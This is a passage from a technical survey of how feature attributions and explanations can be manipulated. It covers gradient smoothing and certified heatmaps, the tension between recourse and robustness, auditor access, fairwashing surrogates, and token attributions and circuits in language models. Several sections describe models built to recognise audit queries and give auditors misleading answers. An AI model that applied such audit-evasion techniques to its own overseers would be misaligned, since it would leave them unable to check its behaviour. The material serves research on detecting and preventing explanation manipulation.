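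The optimizer needs to know how the attribution responds to a small change in the image, which for gradients means the second derivative of the network. In a ReLU network this is zero almost everywhere, and the search gets no guidance. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore replaced each ReLU during the search with a smooth approximation called softplus:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big).$$

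Softplus follows the sharp corner of a ReLU more closely as $\beta$ increases. After the search ended, the image was tested on the original ReLU network.

"Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame" describes an experiment on 100 ImageNet photographs, a VGG-16 network and six attribution methods, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients and LRP. For each method, the experimenters altered every photograph so that its heatmap would match that of another, randomly chosen photograph. A picture of a dog might end up with the heatmap of a cat. The manipulated heatmaps closely resembled their targets, and the changes to the photographs were hard to see. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the outputs was on the order of 0.001. Three other networks gave comparable results.

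Similar attacks also work on newer types of model. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) presents one for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP's heatmaps show how well each patch of an image fits a given word. In one example, the model still recognised a bench after the attack, but its heatmap moved to the surroundings. Across three datasets and three versions of CLIP, no probability in the paper's table changed by more than 0.004. The overlap between the most highlighted patches before and after the attack (1 if they are the same) fell to 0.45–0.55 on ImageNet, but only to 0.73–0.87 on Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs.

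CLIP turns each image into a list of numbers before comparing it with text. For two of the three versions, the similarity between the original and altered lists on ImageNet was only about 0.81, so an auditor who compared those lists would have noticed more than one who compared the probabilities.

### Why curvature matters

Dombrowski and colleagues traced the problem to the curvature of the network's output. The inputs that receive the same score $g$ as the original image form a surface, and the gradient at each point is perpendicular to it. The manipulator tries to move along this surface to a point where the gradient has a different direction. Such a point is nearby only if the surface bends sharply.

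To turn this into a bound, let $n = \nabla g / \|\nabla g\|$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, which preserves the relative importance of the pixels. Move along the surface in a direction $u$, also of length 1. The gradient changes at the rate $Hu$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $g$. Part of this change only makes the gradient longer or shorter, and the rest turns it, so $n$ changes at a rate of at most $\|Hu\| / \|\nabla g\|$. If the gradient's length never falls below $c$ on the part of the surface we are considering, adding up these changes along the shortest path gives

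$$\|n(x') - n(x)\| \le \frac{\max \|H\|}{c}\; d(x, x'),$$

where $d(x, x')$ is the length of that path.

In a network built from softplus units, each term of $H$ contains exactly one second derivative of softplus, multiplied by weights and by first derivatives that never exceed 1. The second derivative of softplus is at most $\beta/4$. Hence $\max\|H\|$ is at most $\beta$ times a constant that depends on the weights, and

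$$\|n(x') - n(x)\| \le \beta\,C\,d(x, x').$$

As $\beta$ grows, softplus approaches ReLU, whose gradient jumps, so the bound becomes uninformative. The bound can also be loose for small $\beta$, because the constant $C$ involves products of the weight sizes in all the layers, which can be enormous in a deep network, and because two images that look alike may be far apart along a winding surface. The bound is mainly useful for identifying what to reduce.

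### Smoothing the attribution

The remedy that Dombrowski and colleagues propose is to leave the model as it is but compute the attribution from a copy in which softplus with a small $\beta$ replaces each ReLU. On the loan model the effect is easy to calculate. Since $\min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \text{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$, the smoothed gradient gives savings a score of

$$\sigma\big(\beta(x_1 - x_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

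and gives income the rest of 1. With $\beta = 1$, the applicant with £20,000 and £2,010 gets $(0.5025, 0.4975)$ for income and savings, and the altered form gets $(0.4975, 0.5025)$. The complete reversal has become a change of 0.005.

SmoothGrad does something similar by averaging over noise. For a single ReLU, the two methods are identical if the noise follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve much like the normal one. The average of $\text{relu}(z - \epsilon)$ over this noise is $\text{softplus}_\beta(z)$, because the second derivative of softplus is the density of the noise. This identity doesn't hold for deep networks, but Dombrowski and colleagues found that the two methods still produced similar-looking heatmaps. The softplus version takes one pass through the network, compared with 10 to 50 for SmoothGrad.

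Lowering $\beta$ to around 1 recovered the original heatmaps from manipulated images. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can target the smoothed attribution directly. In 100 such attempts for each of two methods, the results matched their targets much less closely than before. So smoothing makes input manipulation harder but doesn't rule it out.

The smoothed attribution describes the smoothed model, which may behave differently from the one making decisions. The refused applicant in the earlier examples had £20,000 of income and £10,000 of savings, and extra savings would not have helped them. With $\beta = 1$ savings get a score of 0.0003, which is harmless, but with $\beta = 0.1$ they get 0.31. Sarpong and Commey soften this objection. They report that, under certain conditions, smoothing makes an attribution steadier without making it a worse guide to how the output responds to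 a chosen set of perturbations. In their account, the tension is between describing the model at one point and describing it on average over a neighbourhood.

Smoothing also offers no protection if the weights themselves are misleading. The bank's manipulated score is linear, so it has no curvature and its gradient is the same for every applicant, but that gradient still hides the reliance on gender. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) makes the same point about image networks, where a very stable heatmap can highlight the wrong region.

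### Robustness work in 2025 and 2026

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, studied adversarial training, since a network that resists small changes to its input might also have a steadier gradient. After this training, gradient heatmaps changed less when the researchers added random noise to the images. But the training worsened relative output stability, which compares the relative change in an attribution with the change in the logits. A high value means that the attribution changes a lot while the outputs change little, which is what a manipulator wants.

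Bhusal and colleagues then added a block that blurs the network's internal feature maps during adversarial training. The table gives their results for the plain gradient. ImageNette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, FashionMNIST (%) | 89.9 | 79.9 | 80.3 |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) | 90.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 |
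| Accuracy, ImageNette (%) | 96.3 | 70.8 | 66.6 |
| Relative output stability, FashionMNIST (lower is better) | 11.03 | 13.12 | 11.77 |
| Relative output stability, CIFAR-10 | 2.33 | 2.55 | 2.54 |
| Relative output stability, ImageNette | 2.74 | 2.88 | 2.77 |

Blurring recovered some of the lost stability, but ordinary training still had the best score on all three datasets and by far the best accuracy. The measure may overstate the harm from adversarial training, which is designed to make the outputs respond less to the input. That shrinks the ratio's denominator, so the ratio can rise even if the attribution has become steadier. Participants in a 65-person study rated the heatmaps from the blurred networks as more trustworthy, but these ratings don't measure whether the heatmaps were harder to manipulate.

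A guarantee would be stronger evidence than an average. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, provide one for individual pixels. They first reduce a heatmap to two categories, the top $K$% of pixels and the rest, and then recompute it on 100 copies of the image with random noise added. If a pixel falls in the same category in a large enough share of the copies, they certify it. No change to the image smaller than a certain radius can then move that pixel to the other category in the smoothed heatmap. With noise of standard deviation $s$ and a required share $\tau$, the radius is

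$$R = s\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Their main settings were $s = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, which give $R = 0.10$.

At this radius, if colour values run from 0 to 1 and the change is spread evenly over a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, each value can move by only about 0.00026, less than a tenth of one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. Even so, Anani and colleagues could certify almost no pixels in heatmaps computed at the input layer with the plain gradient, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients. LRP did better, and the best was RISE, which covers random parts of the image, records how the output changes and averages the results.

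Certified pixels aren't necessarily informative. At the last layer of one network, the gradient produced an almost constant grid pattern, which was easy to certify. But on a grid of four photographs, this gradient was no better than chance at picking out the one that contained the class being explained. The guarantee also assumes a fixed network, so it doesn't cover retraining of the kind Heo and colleagues carried out.

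### A steady attribution cannot always point to recourse

All these remedies assume that similar inputs should get similar attributions. This conflicts with another reasonable demand, that rejected applicants should be able to learn from an attribution which way to change their features to get accepted. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2023), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, prove that for some models no attribution method can meet both demands.

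One of their examples is a website that accepts a profile photograph only if the person stands out from the background. Let $x$ be the brightness of the background minus that of the person, in suitable units. Suppose the site accepts the photograph if $|x|$ exceeds 1, so the background can be either sufficiently lighter or sufficiently darker than the person. Suppose a user can change $x$ by at most 1.1.

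A user with a rejected photograph can succeed by lowering $x$ below −1 if they start below 0.1, and by raising it above 1 if they start above −0.1. This leaves three groups:

- From −1 to −0.1, only lowering $x$ works, so the attribution must be negative.
- From 0.1 to 1, only raising $x$ works, so the attribution must be positive.
- Between −0.1 and 0.1, either direction works, so the attribution may have either sign but can't be zero, because zero points nowhere.

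If the attribution varies continuously and is negative at −0.1 and positive at 0.1, it must be zero somewhere in between. At that point, the user could fix the photograph by changing it in either direction, but the attribution indicates neither. For a model that outputs $x^2$, the gradient is $2x$, which is zero exactly where the person and the background are equally bright. SmoothGrad also gives $2x$, so smoothing doesn't help.

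The conflict depends on how much the user can change $x$. If the limit were 0.9, no user with $x$ between −0.1 and 0.1 could succeed, and an attribution of zero there would be harmless. If the limit were 2.1, every rejected user could succeed by lowering $x$, and the attribution could be negative for all of them. The conflict arises when the group that can succeed by lowering $x$ overlaps with the group that can succeed by raising it, but neither contains the other.

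The general theorem covers any number of features, any limit on how far the user can move, and any goal defined by the model's outputs before and after the change, as long as the goal is neither impossible nor already met by everyone. For each such combination, Fokkema and colleagues construct a continuous model for which no attribution method is continuous and also always points to an available recourse. Continuity is a weak robustness requirement, since a continuous attribution can still change very fast, so the impossibility also holds for stricter requirements such as the curvature bound.

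The theorem proves that some models have this conflict, but many don't. If the region of accepted inputs is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two accepted inputs stays inside it, each rejected input has a single nearest accepted point, and that point varies continuously with the input. An attribution that points to it has both properties. The loan model is of this kind. An applicant who can't leave the flagged postcode needs $x_1$ and $x_2$ to be at least 3, so the nearest approved point for someone at $(2, 10)$ is $(3, 10)$. The attribution is $(1, 0)$, which correctly indicates that the applicant needs another £10,000 of income.

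When recourse and stable attributions conflict, Fokkema and colleagues would put recourse first, because an applicant who asks how to get approved needs correct advice more than consistent advice. Two nearly identical applicants may then receive opposite suggestions that are both correct, so a sudden jump in an attribution does not prove that someone has tampered with it.

The jumps matter even if almost no user is exactly at one. With the photographs, an attribution that always points to the nearer solution jumps only at $x = 0$, but everyone close to zero has a near neighbour who gets the opposite advice. A more complicated model can have such points close to every user.

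Another solution is to describe the input differently. If the explanation uses contrast, $|x|$, it can tell every rejected user to increase it, though they must still work out how. Fokkema and colleagues also suggest reporting every direction that works. Users at −0.01 and 0.01 would then both read that they can make the background either lighter or darker. A user who moves past 0.1 loses one option, but the other remains valid. The theorem doesn't rule this out because it covers only methods that return a single list of numbers.

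## What an outside auditor can verify

People examining a model often have to rely on attributions supplied by the party they are examining. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings, such as a developer debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, in which the two sides want different things. For example, an applicant refused a loan wants grounds to contest the decision, which the lender would prefer not to provide. The lender also chooses the model and the settings of the explanation method.

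Any of these choices can look legitimate. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest on the same diabetes data. The two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but their SHAP explanations differed even for a patient on whom they agreed. On a breast cancer dataset, the SHAP explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same classifier trained on random labels. So a plausible attribution is poor evidence that the model has learned anything at all.

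### Explanations only

An auditor who sees only explanations can check very little. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare a remote service to a nightclub bouncer who turns someone away and gives a false reason. They prove that a user who receives a single explanation can't rule out that it is false.

The loan model $\min(x_1, x_2) - x_3$ refuses the applicant with £20,000 of income, £10,000 of savings and a flagged postcode. The lender could claim that it refuses everyone who earns less than £30,000. That rule ignores the postcode but also refuses this applicant, so nothing in their letter contradicts it.

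Two applicants who compare letters can check more than one applicant can alone. Someone with the same income and savings who lives elsewhere scores 2 and gets the loan, which contradicts the stated rule. But a lender that records dozens of features can usually point to another difference between them.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies a related kind of explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have reversed the decision. The paper proves that if the provider could be using any model and any explanation method, an auditor who sees only the explanations can't tell whether the provider has picked a convenient one. Knowing that the model is simple helps, because it rules out some combinations of explanations.

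An auditor can check whether a lender's attributions are consistent with one another. Suppose the auditor knows that the lender's score is linear and that the baseline income is £50,000. If income gets an attribution of −2.4 for someone who earns £20,000, it must get −1.6 for someone who earns £30,000. Any other number means the lender has made a mistake or is lying. However, the lender could invent a linear model and report that model's attributions to everyone, and they would all be consistent.

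### Explanations and queries

If the auditor can also submit inputs and see the outputs, they can check whether an explanation reflects the model's behaviour at all. Bordt and colleagues argue that the lender's explanations then become redundant, because the auditor can test the model directly, for example by removing the postcode flag from the refused application. An auditor who still wants an attribution can calculate one, choosing the baseline and background sample themselves instead of relying on the lender's choices.

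The lender still controls the model, which may respond differently to the auditor's queries than to real applications, as the manipulated classifiers built by Slack and colleagues did.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, turn this attack into a general claim. They call a model's explanations fair if people who are alike in every relevant respect get the same distribution of explanations whatever group they belong to:

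$$P(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x, A = a) = P(E(X) \in \cdot \mid X_{\text{rel}} = x, A = b).$$

Here $E(X)$ is the explanation, $X_{\text{rel}}$ holds the relevant features, and $a$ and $b$ are values of a protected attribute $A$, such as sex. The proposition states that for any explanation method that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, there is a fair model and an unfair model with identical distributions of explanations. The paper concludes that such methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying that a model reaches its decisions fairly.

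One proof sketch starts with an unfair model and builds another that agrees with it on real applicants but gives the same answers as a fair model to the auditor's queries. Since the auditor sees only those answers, the explanations are the same as for the fair model.

The sketch supports a narrower claim than the proposition. Under the definition, a model's fairness depends on its explanations, so two models that give every person the same explanation are either both fair or both unfair. The proposition is consistent with this only because it compares overall distributions of explanations, which can match even if different people receive them. An auditor who knew which explanation each person received could tell such models apart. The sketch relies on a different idea of unfairness, based on how the model treats real applicants.

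The manipulation works only if the model can recognise the auditor's queries. If the auditor submits the records of real applicants through the ordinary application form, the altered model has to treat them as it treats everyone else. The theorem by Anders and colleagues concerns the derivatives that the data leave free, so Popoola and Sheppard overstate it when they cite it as proof that no axiomatic method can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones. In the bank example, the projected gradient still revealed the model's reliance on gender.

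An auditor who uses only realistic inputs can't distinguish the lender that penalises the postcode from the one that penalises the branch. Inputs that pair the postcode with another branch would distinguish them, but no real applicant has that combination, so a dishonest lender can design its model to detect the test.

An auditor who sees only inputs and outputs also cannot detect calculations that cancel out. A program could read an applicant's ethnicity, subtract a point and then add it back, though this would make no difference to any applicant.

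An auditor can try to catch a company that gives auditors false answers by comparing those answers with a record of decisions about real people. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) tests this method on census data. The simulated company changed its answers until the protected group's rate of favourable decisions was at least 80% of the other group's. When it did this by giving extra favourable answers to the protected group, the audit caught it 70% of the time. The detection rate was 80% when it changed answers at random and 57% when it shifted scores. The method checks decisions, so it can expose false answers but doesn't identify the feature behind them.

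### Surrogate models and real decisions

Companies sometimes explain a complicated model with a surrogate, a simple model such as a logistic regression trained to copy the original's decisions. People then read the surrogate's coefficients as feature attributions for the whole model. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced the term and gave an algorithm for finding simple rule lists that make unfair decisions look fair.

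The usual test of a surrogate is fidelity, the share of people for whom it gives the same decision as the original model. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, measured how much unfairness a surrogate can hide while passing this test. They trained four kinds of black-box model on each of four datasets. They then trained surrogates to match these models' decisions for one group of people, the "suing group", while limiting how unfair each surrogate could be.

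Logistic regression surrogates could be less than half as unfair as the original model while agreeing with it on more than 92% of people in census data, 96% in a bank's marketing data, 81% in COMPAS and 90% in credit card data. The credit card result is less impressive because the original models' approval rates for men and women differed by only two or three percentage points. On COMPAS, the gap between racial groups was 24 to 28 points, and surrogates that hid half of it agreed with the original less often.

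High fidelity can also be uninformative when a model makes the same decision in most cases. If a model approves 8% of applicants, a surrogate that refuses everyone agrees with it 92% of the time and has no gap in approval rates between groups.

Testing a fairwashed surrogate on people the company hadn't seen may not expose it. Aïvodji and colleagues found that surrogates had similar fidelity and unfairness on a separate test set and on the suing group. The surrogates also carried over to other models. In one census example, a surrogate that agreed with a neural network 95% of the time agreed with three other kinds of model 93% to 95% of the time. A company could therefore update its model and keep using the old explanation.

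Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, look instead at where the surrogate makes its mistakes. Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 people in group A and 40 of 100 in group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. Each of the three surrogates below disagrees with the model on 20 of the 200 people, so each has 90% fidelity.

| Surrogate | Wrongly refused (A, B) | Wrongly approved (A, B) | Approved (A, B) | Gap shown |
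|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same error rates in both groups | 6, 4 | 4, 6 | 58, 42 | 16 |
| Errors cancel within each group | 6, 4 | 6, 4 | 60, 40 | 20 |
| Fairwashed | 10, 0 | 0, 10 | 50, 50 | 0 |

The fairwashed surrogate hides the gap by making opposite mistakes in the two groups. Shamsabadi and colleagues' method, FRAUD-Detect, looks for this pattern by calculating, for each group, how often the surrogate agrees with the model's approvals and with its refusals. It then compares the two groups' rates using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, and flags the surrogate if the result exceeds a threshold. The auditor needs only the surrogate, people's data and the decisions they received.

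An honest surrogate can also understate unfairness. If it has the same error rates in both groups, agreeing with a share $T$ of approvals and wrongly approving a share $F$ of refusals, the gap it shows is

$$\Delta_{\text{surrogate}} = (T - F)\,\Delta_{\text{model}}.$$

With $T = 0.9$ and $F = 0.1$, a gap of 20 points shrinks to 16. Shamsabadi and colleagues state a theorem that fairwashing cannot be completely eliminated whenever the original model is unfair. They prove this for an imperfect surrogate with equal error rates, but the surrogate in the middle row is also imperfect and shows the full gap.

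The detection threshold is hard to choose. That surrogate's divergence is between 0.03 and 0.04, depending on which group comes first, so a threshold of 0.03 would flag it even though it reproduces the gap exactly. A looser threshold can miss real manipulation. Shamsabadi and colleagues simulated a company that knew about the detector and wanted to hide a gap of 21.4 points on COMPAS. With a threshold of 0.2, it could hide the whole gap without being caught, while a threshold of 0.1 let it reduce the reported gap only to 10.7 points.

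An auditor with these data can find the gap without the surrogate, because the real decisions show approval rates of 60% and 40%. FRAUD-Detect serves the narrower purpose of judging whether the explanation distorts those decisions. Shamsabadi and colleagues tested it only for differences in approval rates between two groups.

### Testing the named features on real people

For explanations of individual decisions, Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, propose a test called AXE. It rests on the idea that if an explanation names the right features, those features should be enough to predict what the model did. The test works as follows:

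1. Take a person and the few features that their explanation ranks as most important.
2. Find the real people in the data who are most similar to them on those features, ignoring all the others.
3. Predict the model's output for this person from its outputs for those neighbours.
4. Compare the prediction with the model's actual output, and repeat for everyone in the data.

The score is the share of correct predictions. Each person's neighbours depend on their own explanation, so two people can have different important features.

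Rawal and colleagues illustrate this with data in four clusters, centred at $(2, 2)$, $(-2, 2)$, $(-2, -2)$ and $(2, -2)$, and a model that outputs 1 when $x_1$ is positive. If the explanation for a person at $(2, 2)$ is $x_1$, the neighbours come from the two clusters on the right. The model outputs 1 for all of them, so the prediction is correct. If the explanation is $x_2$, the neighbours come from the two clusters at the top, where the model outputs 1 for only half of them, so the prediction is no better than chance.

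Most other tests change the named feature and check whether the output changes. In this example, a small change to $x_1$ wouldn't alter the output, so $x_1$ would look as unimportant as $x_2$. A change large enough to cross zero would often produce an input unlike any real person, and a manipulated model can behave differently on such inputs. AXE avoids the problem because it uses only the model's outputs for real people.

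To test AXE against manipulation, Rawal and colleagues repeated the Slack attack on a German credit dataset, COMPAS and the communities data. They built ten models that decided by race or sex but led LIME or SHAP to identify an innocuous "foil" feature instead. They then wrote single-feature explanations by hand and scored them with AXE. Explanations that named the protected feature scored between 0.955 and 1.000, while those that named a foil scored between 0.680 and 0.765. The correct explanation scored higher for all ten models, which is the 100% detection rate they report. A test that changes the important features failed for three of the ten models, and one that changes the unimportant features failed for seven.

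Ten related models on three datasets are a small sample, and the experiment included the right answer among the options AXE scored. An auditor who received only the foil explanation would see a score of, say, 0.76 and would have to try other features to learn that one scored higher. They could run AXE on every feature, but then they would be testing the model directly, as Bordt and colleagues recommend, and wouldn't need the explanation. Testing one feature at a time can also miss features that matter only in combination. If the model in the four-cluster example output 1 when $x_1$ and $x_2$ had the same sign, each feature alone would score about 0.5, the same as an irrelevant one. Rawal and colleagues suggest averaging over different numbers of features, which would include the pair.

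Duplicate features are a harder problem because AXE cannot show which one the model uses. If every man in the data has the title Mr and every woman has the title Ms, the people nearest to an applicant by sex are also the nearest by title. The predictions are identical, so AXE must give the same score to an explanation that names sex and one that names title.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* that AXE can determine when protected attributes are used to make predictions. That claim is too strong if such duplicates exist. Two of their principles also conflict in this case: models with different internal mechanisms should get different explanations, and behaviour on unrealistic inputs shouldn't affect an explanation. The two lenders' models use different features, one penalising the postcode and the other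 the branch, but their outputs differ only on unrealistic inputs. No method can satisfy both principles for these two models, and AXE follows the second.

### The full model and training record

An auditor with the weights can look for manipulation directly. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) compares how useful these resources are for different tasks. More data and compute improved estimates of a model's fairness more than deeper access to the model did. Access was decisive for detecting manipulation, and seeing the early hidden layers helped most. This makes sense because a gap between groups is a property of the outputs, while a model that behaves differently under audit must distinguish audits from normal use somewhere in its internal computation.

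An auditor who has the weights can also calculate a guaranteed upper limit on how far anyone could move a gradient-based attribution by changing the input or the weights within stated bounds. Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022) do this in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* by replacing each number in the network with an interval that contains all its possible values, then carrying the intervals forwards through the network and backwards through the gradient calculation.

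The loan model, for example, computes $\min(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - \text{relu}(x_1 - x_2)$. Suppose each of an applicant's two amounts may be off by up to 0.1, which is £1,000 of income or £100 of savings. For the applicant at $(2, 10)$, the difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −8.2 and −7.8. The ReLU is off throughout this interval, so the gradient must be 1 for income and 0 for savings. For an applicant at $(2.00, 2.01)$, the difference lies between −0.21 and 0.19, so the ReLU could be on or off, and each gradient could be anything from 0 to 1.

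The limits are differentiable, so a developer can also train a network to make them tighter. Wicker and colleagues report that, of the training methods they tested, only theirs produced networks with such certificates on all six datasets. However, the intervals tend to be loose in large networks because interval arithmetic doesn't account for how quantities depend on one another. For example, if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts $x - x$ between −1 and 1, although it is always 0.

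A certificate covers only changes up to a stated size from a particular model. If no one can move any of the bank's original weights, $(0.9, 0.1, 0)$, by more than 0.01, gender is certain to keep the largest weight. But the bank's manipulation moved one weight by 1,000. Because the manipulated model's score is linear, an auditor who received only that model would get a perfect certificate for its misleading gradient.

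Access to the code and the training record has similar limits. An auditor can check that the lender implemented SHAP properly but, as Bordt and colleagues point out, usually can't show that one reasonable baseline or network design was the wrong choice. With a complete training record, an auditor could detect X-hacking, the search for an accurate model with a convenient attribution, but the lender can leave out the unwanted runs.

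Hinns and colleagues show how much a provider can hide even after disclosing its code, random seeds and selection rule. In their example, Bob, the provider, explains decisions by listing changes that would reverse them, and says he always picks the explanation that changes the fewest features. In fact he also avoids any explanation that mentions sex, relationship or marital status. Alice, the auditor, finds that the first ten explanations are all consistent with Bob's stated rule, but that eight of the first hundred change more features than necessary.

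If 8% of cases break the rule, Alice has a 43% chance of finding none in a random sample of ten, and she would need to sample 36 for a 95% chance of catching one. But she can catch Bob only because he stated a rule that distinguishes between his options. He could instead look at all the explanations and then announce a different reasonable rule, such as the smallest overall change, that ranks his favourite first.

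Detecting manipulation is harder still if Alice doesn't know the random seeds. Hinns and colleagues compared 100 pairs of runs, in which one run could change any feature and the other had to leave the sensitive ones alone. In 25 pairs, the restricted run changed fewer features on average, so an auditor comparing averages could easily mistake the manipulated explanations for better ones. The researchers recommend reproducible procedures and standard rules over trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards.

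### Proofs about a model that stays secret

Lenders often refuse to disclose their models' weights. *ExpProof* (2025) offers a way to verify an explanation without seeing them. It uses zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs.

Before handling any applications, the lender publishes two commitments, one to its network's weights and one to a random number. A commitment hides a value but prevents the lender from changing it later. The network's architecture and LIME's settings are public, including how LIME generates altered copies of the input and how it weights them.

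When an application arrives, the lender runs the network on it and on altered copies of it, then fits LIME's linear model to the results. The lender gives the applicant the decision, the explanation and a proof that both came from the committed weights. So that the proof doesn't have to repeat every step of the fitting, the lender also supplies a solution to a companion problem, the dual, whose value cannot exceed the lowest error LIME could achieve. If this value is within a small tolerance of the explanation's error, then the explanation's error is within that tolerance of the lowest possible.

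This prevents the bank from inventing an attribution, using one model to decide and another to explain, or rerunning LIME for a particular applicant until it gets a convenient answer. It doesn't rule out a committed model built to hide discrimination. If the bank committed to the weights $(0.9, 400.1, -1000)$, it would refuse every woman, but a correct run of LIME on its score would show taxes and income mattering far more than gender, and the proof would be valid.

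Commitments could make an audit by queries more reliable, since a lender that has to prove that every answer came from the model it committed to can't swap in a fairer one during the audit. But the committed network can itself contain weights that recognise artificial inputs and treat them differently from real ones, so the auditor would still need to include real applicants' records among the queries.

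## Token attributions and circuits in language models

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts other tokens. A token attribution scores how much each input token contributed to an output, such as the logit of the next word. The problems with feature attributions also apply to token attributions, and some get worse because a word has no natural neutral value and cannot be changed very slightly.

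### What stands in for a missing word

The simplest token attribution removes one token and records how much the output changes. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, write it as

$$\alpha_i = \ell_y(x) - \ell_y(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $\ell_y$ is the logit of the output token $y$, and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text with a stand-in for absence at position $i$. The stand-in might be a padding token, a random word or a row of zeros, or the rest of the sentence might simply close up around the gap. Ordinary language models learn from complete text, so most of these altered texts are off-data inputs, and the model's output for them is extrapolation.

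For example, suppose a model scores film reviews, giving "not bad" +1, "bad" −2 and an empty review 0. To calculate Shapley values for the two words in "not bad", we also need the model's score $s$ for the review "not", which nobody would write. The values are

$$\phi_{\text{not}} = \frac{s + 3}{2}, \qquad \phi_{\text{bad}} = \frac{-1 - s}{2}.$$

If $s = 0$, "not" gets 1.5 and "bad" gets −0.5. If $s = -4$, the two values swap. Two models can therefore give the same output on every review anyone will ever write and still differ in which word gets the larger attribution for this positive review.

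### Gradients and attention

A gradient requires an input that can change slightly, so gradient methods for text use a token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. With images, the model's outputs on real data determine the gradient along the data manifold. Text has no such directions, because the vocabulary is finite and texts of a given length are therefore isolated points in embedding space. Any small step away from one leads to something that isn't text.

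As a result, even the outputs on every possible text, including nonsense, say nothing about the gradient. Let $e_k$ be the embeddings of text $k$, let $v_k$ be any change we want to make to the gradient there, and let $b_k$ be a smooth function that equals 1 near $e_k$ and 0 near every other text. Then

$$F(e) = f(e) + \sum_k \big(v_k \cdot (e - e_k)\big)\, b_k(e)$$

has the same output as $f$ on every text, but its gradient at $e_k$ differs by $v_k$. Projecting the gradient onto the data, which helped with images, can't help here because there is nothing to project onto. Integrated Gradients is more constrained, since completeness fixes the sum of the attributions. But the straight line from the baseline to the text passes through points that aren't text, so the outputs don't determine how the tokens share that sum.

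As with images, a real network has too few weights to match every gradient someone might choose, but misleading an auditor may require changing the gradients on only a few texts.

Attention weights are another popular source of token scores. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each position collects information from other positions as a weighted sum. A token's contribution to that sum is its weight multiplied by its value, the information the model takes from it, so a large weight doesn't always mean that a token is important, though people often read it that way. Suppose a layer gives the first token a fixed weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and the second token's value is always zero. If a developer swaps the weights and multiplies the first token's value by nine, the output is the same for every text, but the second token now has most of the attention despite contributing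 nothing.

### How stable token scores are

Caraker and colleagues, who proved the theorem about ranking features across equally good models, also measured attention in DistilBERT, a small language model. They made ten variants by adding random noise to the weights of its attention layers. For ten sentences, they scored each token by the average attention it received and compared the scores of neighbouring tokens. Of the 59 pairs, 88% reversed rank in more than 10% of the variants. "Not" and "bad" reversed rank in 40% of them. But random noise can damage a model, so the variants may not have been equally good.

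Caraker and colleagues then trained DistilBERT to classify the sentiment of film reviews, using five random seeds. They found that 14.5% of pairs of tokens were unstable, and the average correlation between the models' rankings of the tokens in a sentence was 0.956. Each model is 20% of the total, so a pair counted as unstable if even one model ranked its tokens in a different order from the others. All five models therefore gave the same order for about 85% of pairs. Training for three times as long left the share of unstable pairs at 14.5%.

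They describe these results as suggestive, not as an extension of their theorem, because attention weights aren't SHAP values. This is more cautious than necessary, since the theorem's contradiction applies to any kind of score once two good models order a pair of features differently. Their formula for how strongly boosted trees favour one feature doesn't carry over. A better reason for caution is that attention is a poor measure of a token's contribution, so its instability may not reflect any change in how the models use the words.

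In another experiment, they trained 50 boosted-tree models on posts from online newsgroups, using weighted word counts as features. The most important word was unstable for 60% of posts, and the top three were unstable for 91%, even though the average rank correlation between models was 0.905. In a long list, the correlation can stay high even when the top words change. If two models rank 1,000 words identically except that they swap the first two, the correlation falls by only about 0.00000001, but the word identified as the main reason for the prediction is different.

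### Two nodes that do the same job

Researchers can also attribute a model's behaviour to its internal parts. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) treats a network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is a part of this graph that contains a path from the inputs to the outputs, and researchers use the term for parts they think carry out a particular task. To test a circuit, they typically switch off the rest of the network and check whether the output stays the same.

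*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which this test can't identify a unique circuit. An input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Each of the four candidate circuits keeps a different subset of the two nodes, and any node outside the circuit stays at 0.

| Circuit | Correct on both ordinary inputs? | Output if $X = 0$ and we set $A$ to 1 | Output if $X = 0$ and we set $B$ to 1 |
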